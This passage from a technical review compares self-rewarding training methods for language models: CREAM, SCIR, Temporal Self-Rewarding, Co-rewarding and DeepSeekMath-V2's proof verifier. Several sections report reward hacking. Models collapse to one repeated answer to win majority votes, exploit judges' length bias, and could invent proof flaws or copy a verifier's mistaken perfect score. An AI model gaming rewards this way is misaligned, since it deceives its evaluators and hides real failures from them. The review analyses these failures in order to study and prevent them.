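At M2, CREAM leads the best simple alternative by 0.2 points, which is far too small to mean anything. At M3 it leads by about two points, which is more convincing. But the M3 lead depends on the measure of agreement. It shrinks to 0.8 points with Spearman's correlation instead of Kendall's tau, and almost disappears with TopOrder, which checks only the best and worst answers.

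Most models trained with negative weights on the DPO loss could no longer write fluent sentences. CREAM's first round also leaned towards the reversed labels, but accuracy rose. The difference is that a negative weight widens the reversed margin without limit, while CREAM stops widening it when the preference probability reaches 0.39.

The runs with three judges used three copies of the model, trained at different learning rates. Taking the lowest of the three rewards is a standard way to guard against a judge that overrates an answer, but it helped less here than averaging them. Both versions require more compute than CREAM, which needs only the two latest models.

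Another common safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. DPO's objective already includes this penalty, and the control still collapsed. Fisch and colleagues proposed a related method in 2024 that trains the policy to reproduce the size of the reward differences. If the rewards in a self-rewarding loop come from the previous model's own log-probabilities, an exact copy of that model has zero loss, so there is nothing to learn. When Wang and colleagues ran the method with a prompted judge's scores instead, accuracy fell to 79.49 at M3.

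None of these comparisons tests what CREAM does best, which is preventing collapse. On Llama-3, the control was still slightly above M1 at M3 and collapsed only after that, when the paper compares CREAM with the control alone. Weaker training or averaged judges might also have prevented the collapse.

Two of the variants test whether agreement should be measured over the whole dataset or for each prompt. Giving every prompt its own rate lowered the M3 score by about a point, as one would expect when a single prompt's rate is so noisy. The other variant, which uses ordinary DPO for prompts above a threshold rate, reached 83.38 at M3 with a threshold of 0.9, practically the same as CREAM, and 82.27 with a threshold of 0.5. Skipping regularization on prompts where the judges mostly agreed therefore seems to have done some harm.

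### What accurate labels would add

The researchers also trained a version that replaced the self-judge with InternLM2, a separately trained reward model, and used the correct answers to the training questions to improve its labels. On Llama-3, CREAM scored higher than this version at M3. About nine-tenths of that lead came from GSM8K, where the InternLM2 version's score fell from 80.82 to 76.04 in its second round.

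For Llama-2, which had more to learn, the order is reversed, and outside labels helped more than CREAM. With outside labels, the 7B model's average rose from 49.35 at M1 to 59.35 at M3, a gain of 10 points, compared with 1.16 for CREAM. Regularization can keep a model from fitting bad labels, but it does not supply the information in good ones.

The outside judge also helped Llama-2 when it only replaced M0 as CREAM's second judge and the model still labelled its own answers. Llama-2's average at M2 was 50.16 with the outside judge and 48.83 with M0, the latter slightly below its M1 average. On Llama-3, the two versions were within 0.2 points of each other. The Llama-2 result fits the expectation that agreement is more useful when the second judge makes different mistakes, although the outside judge also had access to correct answers.

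CREAM ranked answers more accurately than the control, both on labelled pairs of its own answers and on RewardBench. Its accuracy was still at most about 70%, which shows that the self-judge's labels are weak.

Results were worse with a prompted judge. Training on its verdicts with ordinary DPO lowered Llama-3's average to 77.62 at M2 and 77.17 at M3. CREAM's loss raised these averages to 80.18 and 80.59, which reversed most of the decline but gave no measurable gain over M1 in this setting.

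### Making two judges in one model agree

CREAM compares one kind of judge at two points in training, whereas *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares two kinds of judge within the same model. Zhou and colleagues trained the openly available Mistral-7B in the usual self-rewarding loop and found that its prompted judge and its implicit reward disagreed about which answer was better on 48% to 52% of pairs in each of the three iterations.

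The researchers take this as a sign that the preference data may be unreliable. The figure is also what one would expect if one of the judges were guessing, since a judge that picks at random disagrees with any other judge half the time, however good the other is. The prompted judge was right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a usable verdict, so the disagreement doesn't show that the implicit reward was bad.

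Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two judges to agree. In each iteration, the model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and a program picks two of them at random as an unlabelled pair. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The implicit judge gives a probability $p$ that the first answer is better, using the original Mistral-7B as the reference.
2. The prompted judge gives its own probability $q$. It doesn't write a critique. The method reads the probability of the symbol that names the first answer, and averages it over two prompt wordings and both orders of the answers.
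3. If either judge is more than 70% sure, a consistency loss pulls the other judge towards it.
4. If both judges prefer the same answer, DPO trains on the pair with that label. Otherwise the DPO term skips the pair.

The labels come from the model in its current state, so unlike in the original self-rewarding loop, they can change during an iteration.

When the implicit judge is sure enough, the loss for the prompted judge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two judges' predictions (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) plus the entropy of the prompted judge's prediction, which is highest when it is undecided. The divergence contains the same entropy with a minus sign, so the two cancel and leave

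$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

with $p$ held fixed. Suppose $p = 0.8$. The loss is 0.92 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.50 at $q = 0.8$, where the judges match exactly. But it is only 0.22 at $q = 1$, so training pushes the prompted judge past agreement and towards certainty. The same thing happens to the implicit judge when the prompted judge is sure.

Zhou and colleagues added the entropy term to prevent both judges from satisfying the loss by staying undecided about everything. The effect is nearly the opposite of CREAM's, which stops the model from becoming more than 80% sure when the consistency rate is 0.8. If both judges are confident but disagree, the more confident one has more influence, and the loss does not measure whether it is also the more accurate one.

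### What SCIR changed

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training (M0) and after three iterations (M3).

| Starting model and source of labels | Length-controlled win rate, M0 to M3 | Plain win rate, M0 to M3 | Average length, M0 to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted judge | 10.65% to 10.74% | 6.35% to 7.22% | 965 to 1,192 |
| Mistral-7B, implicit reward | 10.66% to 14.15% | 6.35% to 11.43% | 952 to 1,390 |
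| Mistral-7B, outside reward model | 10.18% to 15.91% | 5.89% to 10.68% | 945 to 1,291 |
| Mistral-7B, SCIR | 10.81% to 24.92% | 5.96% to 23.85% | 953 to 1,941 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted judge | 23.52% to 24.01% | 16.14% to 28.44% | 1,549 to 2,871 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.06% to 35.02% | 17.64% to 35.90% | 1,576 to 2,161 |

The fifth row resembles exploitation more closely than anything in the CREAM experiments. With a prompted judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct's plain win rate rose by 12.3 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.5 and its answers became almost twice as long. Zhou and colleagues suggest that length bias had created a false improvement. With SCIR, the length-controlled win rate rose by 13 points from the same kind of starting model, and the length of the answers increased much less.

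On the base model, SCIR's answers doubled in length, but most of the improvement remained after correcting for length. Accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed with any of the methods. The paper attributes this to a small learning rate and to training prompts that had little to do with those tests.

Agreement may not be responsible for the whole improvement. SCIR's prompted judge compares two answers, while the baseline's scores one answer at a time. SCIR also averages over several judging prompts, subtracts a penalty for length from the judges' preferences in some iterations, and relabels pairs during training. To see which parts mattered, the researchers repeated the third iteration on Mistral-7B several times, starting from the same M2 (18.49%) and leaving out one part each time:

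| Version of the third iteration | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full SCIR | 24.92% |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.69% |
| Without selecting agreed pairs | 22.43% |
| Without several judging prompts | 23.84% |
| Without the length penalty | 23.44% |
| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.58% |

The adaptive reference model chooses between two reference models so that the implicit reward gives the same verdict with either. The two parts based on agreement mattered most, but each accounts for only about two to two and a half points, a difference that is hard to establish with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Without the consistency loss, the iteration still produced almost two-thirds of its improvement. The paper does not report a run that leaves out both parts at once, which would show how much of the method's improvement depends on agreement.

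The RewardBench results support selecting pairs on which the judges agree. For both SCIR and the ordinary loop, accuracy on those pairs was higher than either judge's overall accuracy. This is expected if the judges make mistakes independently. For example, if one judge is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those ($0.42/0.54$). If the second judge only guesses, accuracy on the agreed pairs is 70%, the same as the first judge's overall accuracy.

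SCIR trains the judges to agree, so their mistakes become less independent. If the judges always give the same verdict, every pair passes the selection, and accuracy on the agreed pairs is just the accuracy of a single judge. The consistency loss therefore weakens the filter. Some evidence suggests that it still helped by making both judges better. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR's accuracy on agreed pairs rose from one iteration to the next, while the ordinary loop's fell. RewardBench's labels come from outside the model, so agreement alone cannot produce that rise. However, the agreed pairs can differ between methods and iterations, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

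### Agreement as the reward

In SCIR and CREAM, agreement decides how the model uses its labels. Later methods reward agreement itself. *KnowRL* (2025) does this for judgments about whether the model can carry out a task. The model proposes a task and then judges it "feasible" or "infeasible" $k$ times. The reward is the share of verdicts that match the majority:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i = \mathrm{Maj}\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}\big]$$

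If five of eight verdicts are "feasible", the reward is 0.625, and if all eight are, it is 1. The model never has to attempt the task to get this reward, so a model that wrongly judges every task feasible would score perfectly. A model could also raise its reward by proposing only obviously easy or obviously impossible tasks.

*ConsistRM* rewards a judge for consistent verdicts and critiques. The reward is −5 if the output has an invalid format, and 0 if the method's derived label for the pair is 0, which apparently marks an undecided case. Like SCIR's selection of pairs, this lets the method skip pairs without a usable label.

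A simplified version of self-rewarding shows how far a model can get by agreeing with itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$. If the current model is also the reference, the formula for the best policy that underlies DPO gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

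Suppose a question has two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta = 1$. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two. This is useful when the model's most likely answer is usually right, and the paper cites work in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But the exponent never changes the order of the answers, so if the more likely answer is wrong, every round raises its probability further.

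## How does comparing new answers with old ones sustain training?

In ordinary self-rewarding training, the current model writes both answers in every preference pair. As it improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so it learns less from each pair. Temporal anchoring uses an earlier or slowly updated version of the model as a point of comparison. That version can write answers for the current judge to reject, or it can do the judging instead.

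Temporal Self-Rewarding takes its rejected answers from an earlier model. CREAM also uses an earlier model, but only to rank the current model's answers. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CREAM, introduced Temporal Self-Rewarding in August 2025 and published it at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

### Why the learning signal shrinks

When the chosen and rejected answers are nearly alike, their gradients almost cancel. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two gradients by $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. The proof assumes that each answer corresponds to exactly one representation, so that the gradient for the text equals the gradient for the representation, and that this gradient varies smoothly with the representation. By the mean value theorem,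 the gradients at two points then differ by at most the distance between the points times $C$, the gradient's fastest rate of change on the line joining them.

The first assumption is doubtful. It relies on a formula for converting probability densities between continuous variables, but text is discrete. The conversion factor also drops out of the gradient only if it doesn't depend on the model's weights, but those weights produce the representations. The bound is therefore better read as a formal version of a plausible intuition than as a proof about real language models.

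The researchers also argue that, as the answers converge, the reward margin (the difference between the two implicit rewards) approaches zero. But the margin starts at zero in any DPO run whose policy begins as a copy of its reference model. That includes the runs in Temporal Self-Rewarding, so this argument doesn't distinguish the two methods.

The measurements are more persuasive. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score gap fell by a factor of nine over four iterations. GPT-4o-mini gave the scores, so a more lenient self-judge cannot explain the drop. The cosine similarity of the representations rose at the same time, but this matches the theory only approximately, because cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, while the bound depends on the distance between them.

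Training did not collapse in these four iterations, although the paper claims that the vanishing gradient leads to collapse. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose each time, from 13.29% to 17.00%, 17.54% and 19.92%. A weaker signal may have slowed the improvement.

### The two phases

Training starts from M0, a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of following instructions and 1,871 examples of judging. Each iteration then has two phases. In the first, anchored rejection, the steps for each prompt are:

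1. The current model and M0 each write seven answers.
2. The current model scores all 14 on the five-point rubric from Yuan and colleagues' work.
3. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one.
4. M0's lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one if it scored below all seven of the current model's answers. Otherwise the current model's own lowest-scoring answer takes that place.

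Training the current model with DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model. In the second phase, called future-guided chosen, the temporary model writes seven more answers to each prompt, and the current model scores them. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen answer from the first phase, it replaces that answer. The rejected answer stays the same. The researchers then discard the temporary model and train the current model with DPO on the revised pairs.

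Suppose M1 is the current model, and it gives these invented scores to the answers for one prompt:

| Source of the answers | Scores | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (initial model) | 3, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 |
| M1 (current model) | 4, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Temporary model | 4, 5, 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 |

Ordinary self-rewarding would pair an M1 answer scored 4 with an M1 answer scored 3, a gap of one point. Anchored rejection replaces the 3 with an M0 answer scored 1, which widens the gap to three points. The second phase replaces the 4 with an answer from the temporary model scored 5, which widens the gap to four.

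If M1 had already given one of its own answers a 5, the second phase could not have changed the pair, because no answer can score higher. This phase therefore stops working when the judge gives nearly every answer a 5.

In the first iteration, M0 is the current model, so all 14 answers come from the same model. Anchored rejection then only doubles the number of answers from which the judge can pick the worst. Old answers enter the training data starting in the second iteration.

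### Results with Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers ran Temporal Self-Rewarding for two iterations and ordinary self-rewarding for four, so each method used four DPO runs. They also tested a version without the temporary model. GPT-4o judged the answers on all the benchmarks.

| Method | DPO runs | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 8.73% | 5.96% | 6.3 |
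| Self-rewarding | 2 | 17.00% | 15.71% | 7.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.92% | 19.69% | 8.8 |
| Past answers only | 2 | 20.96% | 19.69% | 10.2 |
| Past answers only | 4 | 25.73% | 29.06% | 13.4 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 2 | 20.48% | 19.07% | 11.3 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 4 | 27.94% | 29.44% | 14.6 |

The full method finished eight points ahead of ordinary self-rewarding on the length-controlled measure. The plain win rates differ by 9.75 points, more than twice the roughly four-point margin of error for 805 independent comparisons. On Arena-Hard, self-rewarding peaked at 9.4 after three iterations, and the 95% interval around that score doesn't overlap the one around the full method's 14.6.

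The main results list a length-controlled win rate of 20.48% for Temporal Self-Rewarding after its first iteration, but the ablation table lists 24.08%. The two rows otherwise match, and two tables in the appendix also list 20.48%, so 24.08% is probably a mistake.

Old rejected answers account for most of the improvement. With equal numbers of DPO runs, the past-only version achieved 5.8 points of the full method's 8.0-point lead. The temporary model added 2.2 points on the length-controlled measure and 0.4 on the plain one, differences too small to establish from one pair of runs. Wang and colleagues explain the larger effect of old rejected answers by the tendency of an improving model's answers to score consistently high, which leaves more room to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers by using worse rejected answers than by using better chosen ones.

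The comparison does not separate the effect of using old answers from the effect of sampling more. The past-only version draws 14 answers per prompt while ordinary self-rewarding draws seven, so its worst answer will usually be worse. In the first iteration, when the larger sample was its only advantage, the past-only version led by about one point. Drawing 14 answers per prompt for ordinary self-rewarding in every iteration would have shown how much of the later lead came from using old answers.

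The gains came without a loss of accuracy on questions with fixed answers. After two iterations, the Temporal Self-Rewarding model solved 56.3% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 55.0% for the final self-rewarding model and 53.0% for the starting model. It also scored higher on ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and HumanEval (a set of programming tasks). All four leads are within their margins of error, but these tests don't depend on a language-model judge.

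### Other models and longer answers

The paper repeats the comparison with four more models. These are the results after the final iteration:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate, self-rewarding | Length-controlled win rate, temporal | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.37% | 3.41% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.57% | 38.70% | 38.9 | 40.1 |
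| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.53% | 34.01% | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.48% | 30.58% | 12.8 | 15.7 |

The method helped Qwen most. At 70 billion parameters the lead was small, and the plain win rates (33.66% and 32.91%) were nearly equal. One possible reason is that ordinary self-rewarding still worked well at this size, with its Arena-Hard score rising in every iteration, from 26.2 to 38.9.

Answers also became longer. On AlpacaEval, the 8B model's answers averaged 1,324 before preference training, 1,882 after four iterations of self-rewarding and 2,063 after two iterations of Temporal Self-Rewarding. The length correction leaves most of the 8B model's lead intact. In other runs, though, the second iteration raised the plain win rate and lowered the corrected one:

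| Run | Length-controlled win rate, iteration 1 to 2 | Plain win rate, iteration 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.79% to 3.41% | 5.71% to 8.20% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.11% to 30.58% | 32.05% to 35.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 6B outside judge | 22.67% to 22.30% | 24.47% to 28.57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 13B outside judge | 26.61% to 19.87% | 31.30% to 35.40% |

The anchor may encourage this. By the second iteration the current model writes longer answers than M0 did, so when its answers are paired with M0's, the chosen answer will often be the longer one. DPO then rewards length along with quality. The paper describes no length control and doesn't give the lengths of the training pairs, so this explanation is untested. Ordinary self-rewarding shows the same pattern in its last iteration for Mistral and for the 13B outside judge, but the drops are smaller.

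### A wider gap with the same judge

Temporal Self-Rewarding changes which answers the judge compares but does not train the judge. The current model still scores every answer, and its standards can drift when its weights change. The paper does not measure the judge's accuracy, so the higher win rates are not evidence of better judging.

A wide gap in quality makes the judge's task easier. A judge that often misorders two good answers may still recognise an answer from a much weaker model, so fewer labels should depend on random variation in the scores. But a consistent bias can remain. If the judge prefers confident answers and M0 wrote hesitantly, it will reject M0's answer even when that answer is correct.

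To test how much the results depended on the self-judge, Wang and colleagues replaced it with AutoJ, an existing model for evaluating answers, in versions with 6 and 13 billion parameters. With either version, Temporal Self-Rewarding had a higher final plain win rate and Arena-Hard score than ordinary self-rewarding. With the 13B judge, it reached a plain win rate of 35.40% and an Arena-Hard score of 22.4, both well above its results with the self-judge. The researchers conclude that self-judging may have no advantage over a stronger outside judge.

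The length-controlled results are less favourable. With the 13B judge, Temporal Self-Rewarding finished barely ahead of ordinary self-rewarding, at 19.87% compared with 19.59%. It had been clearly ahead after its first iteration, with 26.61% compared with the baseline's best of 21.43%. The self-judge's final 27.94% was higher than any of these. An outside judge can therefore have its own length bias, which an old set of rejected answers does not correct.

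The method already produces data that could reveal judge drift. M0 never changes, and each iteration's judge scores its answers to similar prompts. A steady rise in M0's average score would be a sign that the judge was becoming more lenient. The paper doesn't report these averages.

The paper lists two limitations. The method can only amplify improvement that ordinary self-rewarding already produces, and the researchers did not try combining it with methods that train the judge, such as meta-rewarding.

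### Are old answers too easy to beat?

After several iterations, the current model may rarely write anything as bad as M0's worst answer. Training it to avoid that answer would then teach it little. This is more likely because the rejected answer is always the lowest-scoring one available.

The DPO loss partly limits the influence of easy pairs. Its gradient includes the weight $1-\sigma(\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward margin. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however bad the rejected answer is. If an easy pair's margin quickly grows to 3, its weight falls to 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. The paper's appendix describes this mechanism correctly, but its claim that old answers keep the gradient strong by keeping the margin large contradicts the paper's own formula, in which a large margin makes the weight small.

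A large gradient may not be useful either, because lowering the probability of text that the model would almost never write can change its weights without improving its answers much.

The past-only version kept improving for four iterations, but its gains shrank after the second. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 5.6 points in the first iteration, then by 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0. The slowdown is consistent with the old answers becoming too easy, but many training methods slow down for other reasons. The full method ran for only two iterations, too few to show a trend.

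Keeping the chosen answers fixed instead worked much worse. SPIN, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, always chooses an answer from a dataset and rejects the model's own. Its best length-controlled win rate was 8.93%, barely above the starting model's 8.73%. A fixed set of chosen answers limits how good the model can become, and once the model's own answers are better, the labels are wrong. Old rejected answers don't have this problem because they only become easier to beat as the model improves.

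J-Zero trains its judge on easier pairs, in which the rejected answer comes from the challenger, and harder pairs, in which it is the solver's own direct answer. Chu and colleagues found that the overall benchmark average was 34.54 with a frozen judge, 35.95 when the judge trained only on the easier pairs, 36.62 with only the harder ones and 37.59 with both. The easier pairs helped, but they could not replace the harder ones. These results come from training a judge, and a policy may respond differently.

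An anchor that advanced over time, such as the model from two iterations earlier, would be harder to beat than M0. It would also bring back some of the convergence the method is meant to prevent. The Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments used only M0 as the anchor.

### Freezing the judge or updating it slowly

Keeping the judge's weights fixed while the policy trains prevents judge drift. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, freezes the judge because a changing reward makes it harder to tell which outputs deserve credit and can destabilise training. Freezing the judge also makes experiments easier to interpret, since any improvement must come from the policy.

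A frozen judge cannot learn to recognise answers better than those it already understands. Chu and colleagues say this is why their policy levelled off after three iterations with a frozen judge. They suggest that by then the judge could no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

A slowly updated copy is a compromise. After each training step, its weights $\bar\theta$ move a small distance towards the policy's weights $\theta$:

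$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

This is called an exponential moving average (EMA), and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the copy changes. If the policy changed once and then stayed the same, a copy with $\alpha = 0.99$ would move halfway to the new weights in 69 steps. With $\alpha = 0.9999$, it would take nearly 7,000.

Most of the evidence on slowly updated copies comes from work on math problems that uses majority votes instead of written verdicts. The model answers a question several times, and its most common final answer becomes the label. Attempts that match this label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The model still judges its own work, but by counting final answers, so the method is limited to questions with short answers that a program can compare.

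### The collapse that Co-rewarding was meant to prevent

Training on the current policy's majority vote works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and early progress matched that of training on correct answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply.

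The reward jumped as accuracy fell, so the model was directly exploiting the reward. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward because attempts that always end in the same answer always match the majority. Using labels that the original model had produced before training kept accuracy stable at a comparable level.

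To prevent this collapse, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, took the vote away from the current policy. In the version called Co-rewarding-II, each training step works like this:

1. A slowly updated copy of the policy, the teacher, answers each question eight times.
2. The teacher's most common final answer becomes the label.
3. The policy also answers the question eight times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label.
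4. GRPO, which compares each reward with the average for its group, updates the policy.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the policy's.

Suppose the correct answer is 142, but the policy has begun to exploit the vote and answers 0 six times and 142 twice. If the policy's own majority answer were the label, the six wrong answers would receive the reward. If the label comes from the teacher instead, and five of its eight answers are 142, the two correct attempts receive the reward. The average reward is then 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

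This protection lasts only while the teacher's majority answer is correct. If the policy keeps making the same mistake, the teacher will gradually learn it. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by raising $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher learns from the policy early on and barely changes later. At the end of a 300-step run, the starting model would still account for a little over a fifth of the teacher's averaged weights.

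### What the slowly updated teacher changed

Zhang and colleagues compared labels from four sources. The table shows accuracy after training on DAPO problems. MATH500 and AMC are tests of competition mathematics.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B: MATH500 | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-8B: AMC | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B: GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 | 42.8 | 70.96 | 17.62 |
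| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 88.40 | 51.66 | 45.0 | 76.72 | 17.92 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 | 49.8 | 78.62 | 19.73 |
| Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.19 | 61.75 | 49.4 | 78.17 | 25.90 |

The slowly updated teacher did better than the frozen one on every test here. The frozen teacher beat the policy's own vote on all three tests with Llama, but on only one with Qwen. Many of the differences are small. For example, Qwen's two-point gap on MATH500 is well within the margin of error, which is about five points with 500 questions.

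Label accuracy is stronger evidence because it shows whether the training standard got better or worse. When the current policy voted on the labels, their accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the reward quickly reached its maximum. Using a frozen teacher instead was enough to prevent this collapse, though label accuracy stayed nearly flat. With a slowly updated teacher, it rose steadily.

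Another version of the method, Co-rewarding-I, gets its labels from the current policy instead of an earlier model. It uses the policy's majority answer to a reworded question as the label for the original, and vice versa. Training remained stable on problems from the MATH dataset but still collapsed on DAPO. The version with the slowly updated teacher was stable on both.

The paper highlights the 94.01% on GSM8K because it beats training on correct answers. On the harder MATH500 and AMC tests, however, training on correct answers scored six to seven points higher for Qwen. Most of the apparent gain on GSM8K probably came from learning to give answers in the form the test expected, since Zhang and colleagues list 27.82% for the untrained Qwen3-8B model, while Chu and colleagues measured 91.66% for the same model.

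### Mixing old and new votes

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines votes from the current policy and a slowly updated copy, instead of taking them all from the copy. With the standard 32 answers per question, 24 come from the current policy and 8 from the copy. Before the vote, a filter removes answers with unusually low entropy, meaning those generated with unusually high confidence.

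Their baseline was the method from Shafayat and colleagues, applied to Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 61.5% to a peak of 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Sampling more answers per question delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. M-GRPO finished at 79.75% with the filter and 79.70% without it. (The results table gives the unfiltered row the baseline's name, but the improvements quoted in the text show that it belongs to M-GRPO.)

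On this test, the slower copy preserved the baseline's best result but hardly improved on it. That is still useful, because choosing the baseline's best checkpoint requires testing against correct answers, and the method is meant to work without them.

If the policy gave the same wrong answer all 24 times, the copy's eight votes could not change the result. They can only help earlier, while the policy's votes are still divided. Co-rewarding-II is safer in this respect because its labels come only from the teacher.

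The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards for majority voting. One, TTRL-Guard, checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the tendency to confirm earlier mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. A slowly updated teacher also depends on those answers, so if the starting model usually gets a question wrong, the teacher's first label for it will probably be wrong too.

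None of these experiments prompted a slowly updated copy of the model to judge open-ended answers, the task on which Meta-Rewarding's judge began to give nearly everything high scores. A slowly updated copy should delay such drift, but it would start with all the biases of the model it came from.

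## Does a meta-judge work better with outside evidence?

Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge had no correct verdicts to learn from, and after one round of training it almost always preferred the judgment with the higher score. Other developers have trained judges, and in one case a meta-judge, on outside evidence such as expert scores, human preferences and problems with known answers. Such evidence can make a judge much more accurate, but it is less clear whether it also improves a meta-judge, because none of the projects below trained the same meta-judge with and without it.

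### Checking whether a reported flaw exists

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by faulty reasoning, and rewarding correct final answers does nothing to discourage this. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe this as a weakness of all training that checks only the outcome. Many theorem-proving tasks don't even have a final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to grade whole proofs. The verifier describes any flaws it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap.

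The researchers, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained the verifier in four steps:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a random sample.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to predict the mathematicians' scores. If the correct score is $s$ and the verifier gives $s'$, it earns $R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$.
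3. Mathematicians then scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores.
4. They trained the verifier again, this time including the meta-verifier's score in its reward.

The last two steps close a loophole. After step 2, a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is

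$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier also gives 0.5 but cites a gap that isn't there, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1. An $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 0 cancels the reward.

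The reward is a product of factors no greater than 1, so the meta-verifier can lower it but cannot make up for a wrong score. If mathematicians have scored a proof, inflating its score therefore always lowers the verifier's reward. In Meta-Rewarding, by contrast, the meta-judge alone decided which judgment was better and could reward inflated scores without limit. The meta-verifier could still have biases about the analyses, for example towards longer ones, and the mathematicians' scores for the proofs would not correct those.

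On proofs held out from training, meta-verification did not make the verifier more accurate at predicting proof scores, but the meta-verifier's average quality score for its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Meta-verification may have made the reasons for the verdicts more faithful. However, the verifier had been trained to raise this score, so some of the increase could come from exploiting the meta-verifier. The paper does not report having mathematicians grade the analyses from before and after, which would show whether they had improved.

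### When the verifier grades without experts

The verifier's scores became the reward for a proof generator. DeepSeek had noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator therefore had to add an analysis of its own proof, and its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\, R_{\text{meta}}\big).$$

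Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the generator's analysis. If the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator's reward is 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong and 0 if it describes the proof as complete.

The incentive for honest self-assessment reverses when the verifier misses an error. If a proof contains a fatal flaw but the verifier gives it a perfect score of 1, a generator that also gives it a 1 can earn the full reward of 1, while one that correctly gives it a 0 earns only 0.76.

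The mathematicians did less as training went on. At first they scored all the training examples for the verifier, and later they reviewed flaws that the verifier had flagged. In the last two iterations, DeepSeek replaced them with an automated procedure that generates many analyses of each proof and has the meta-verifier check the ones that report a flaw. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining cases or sends them to human experts.

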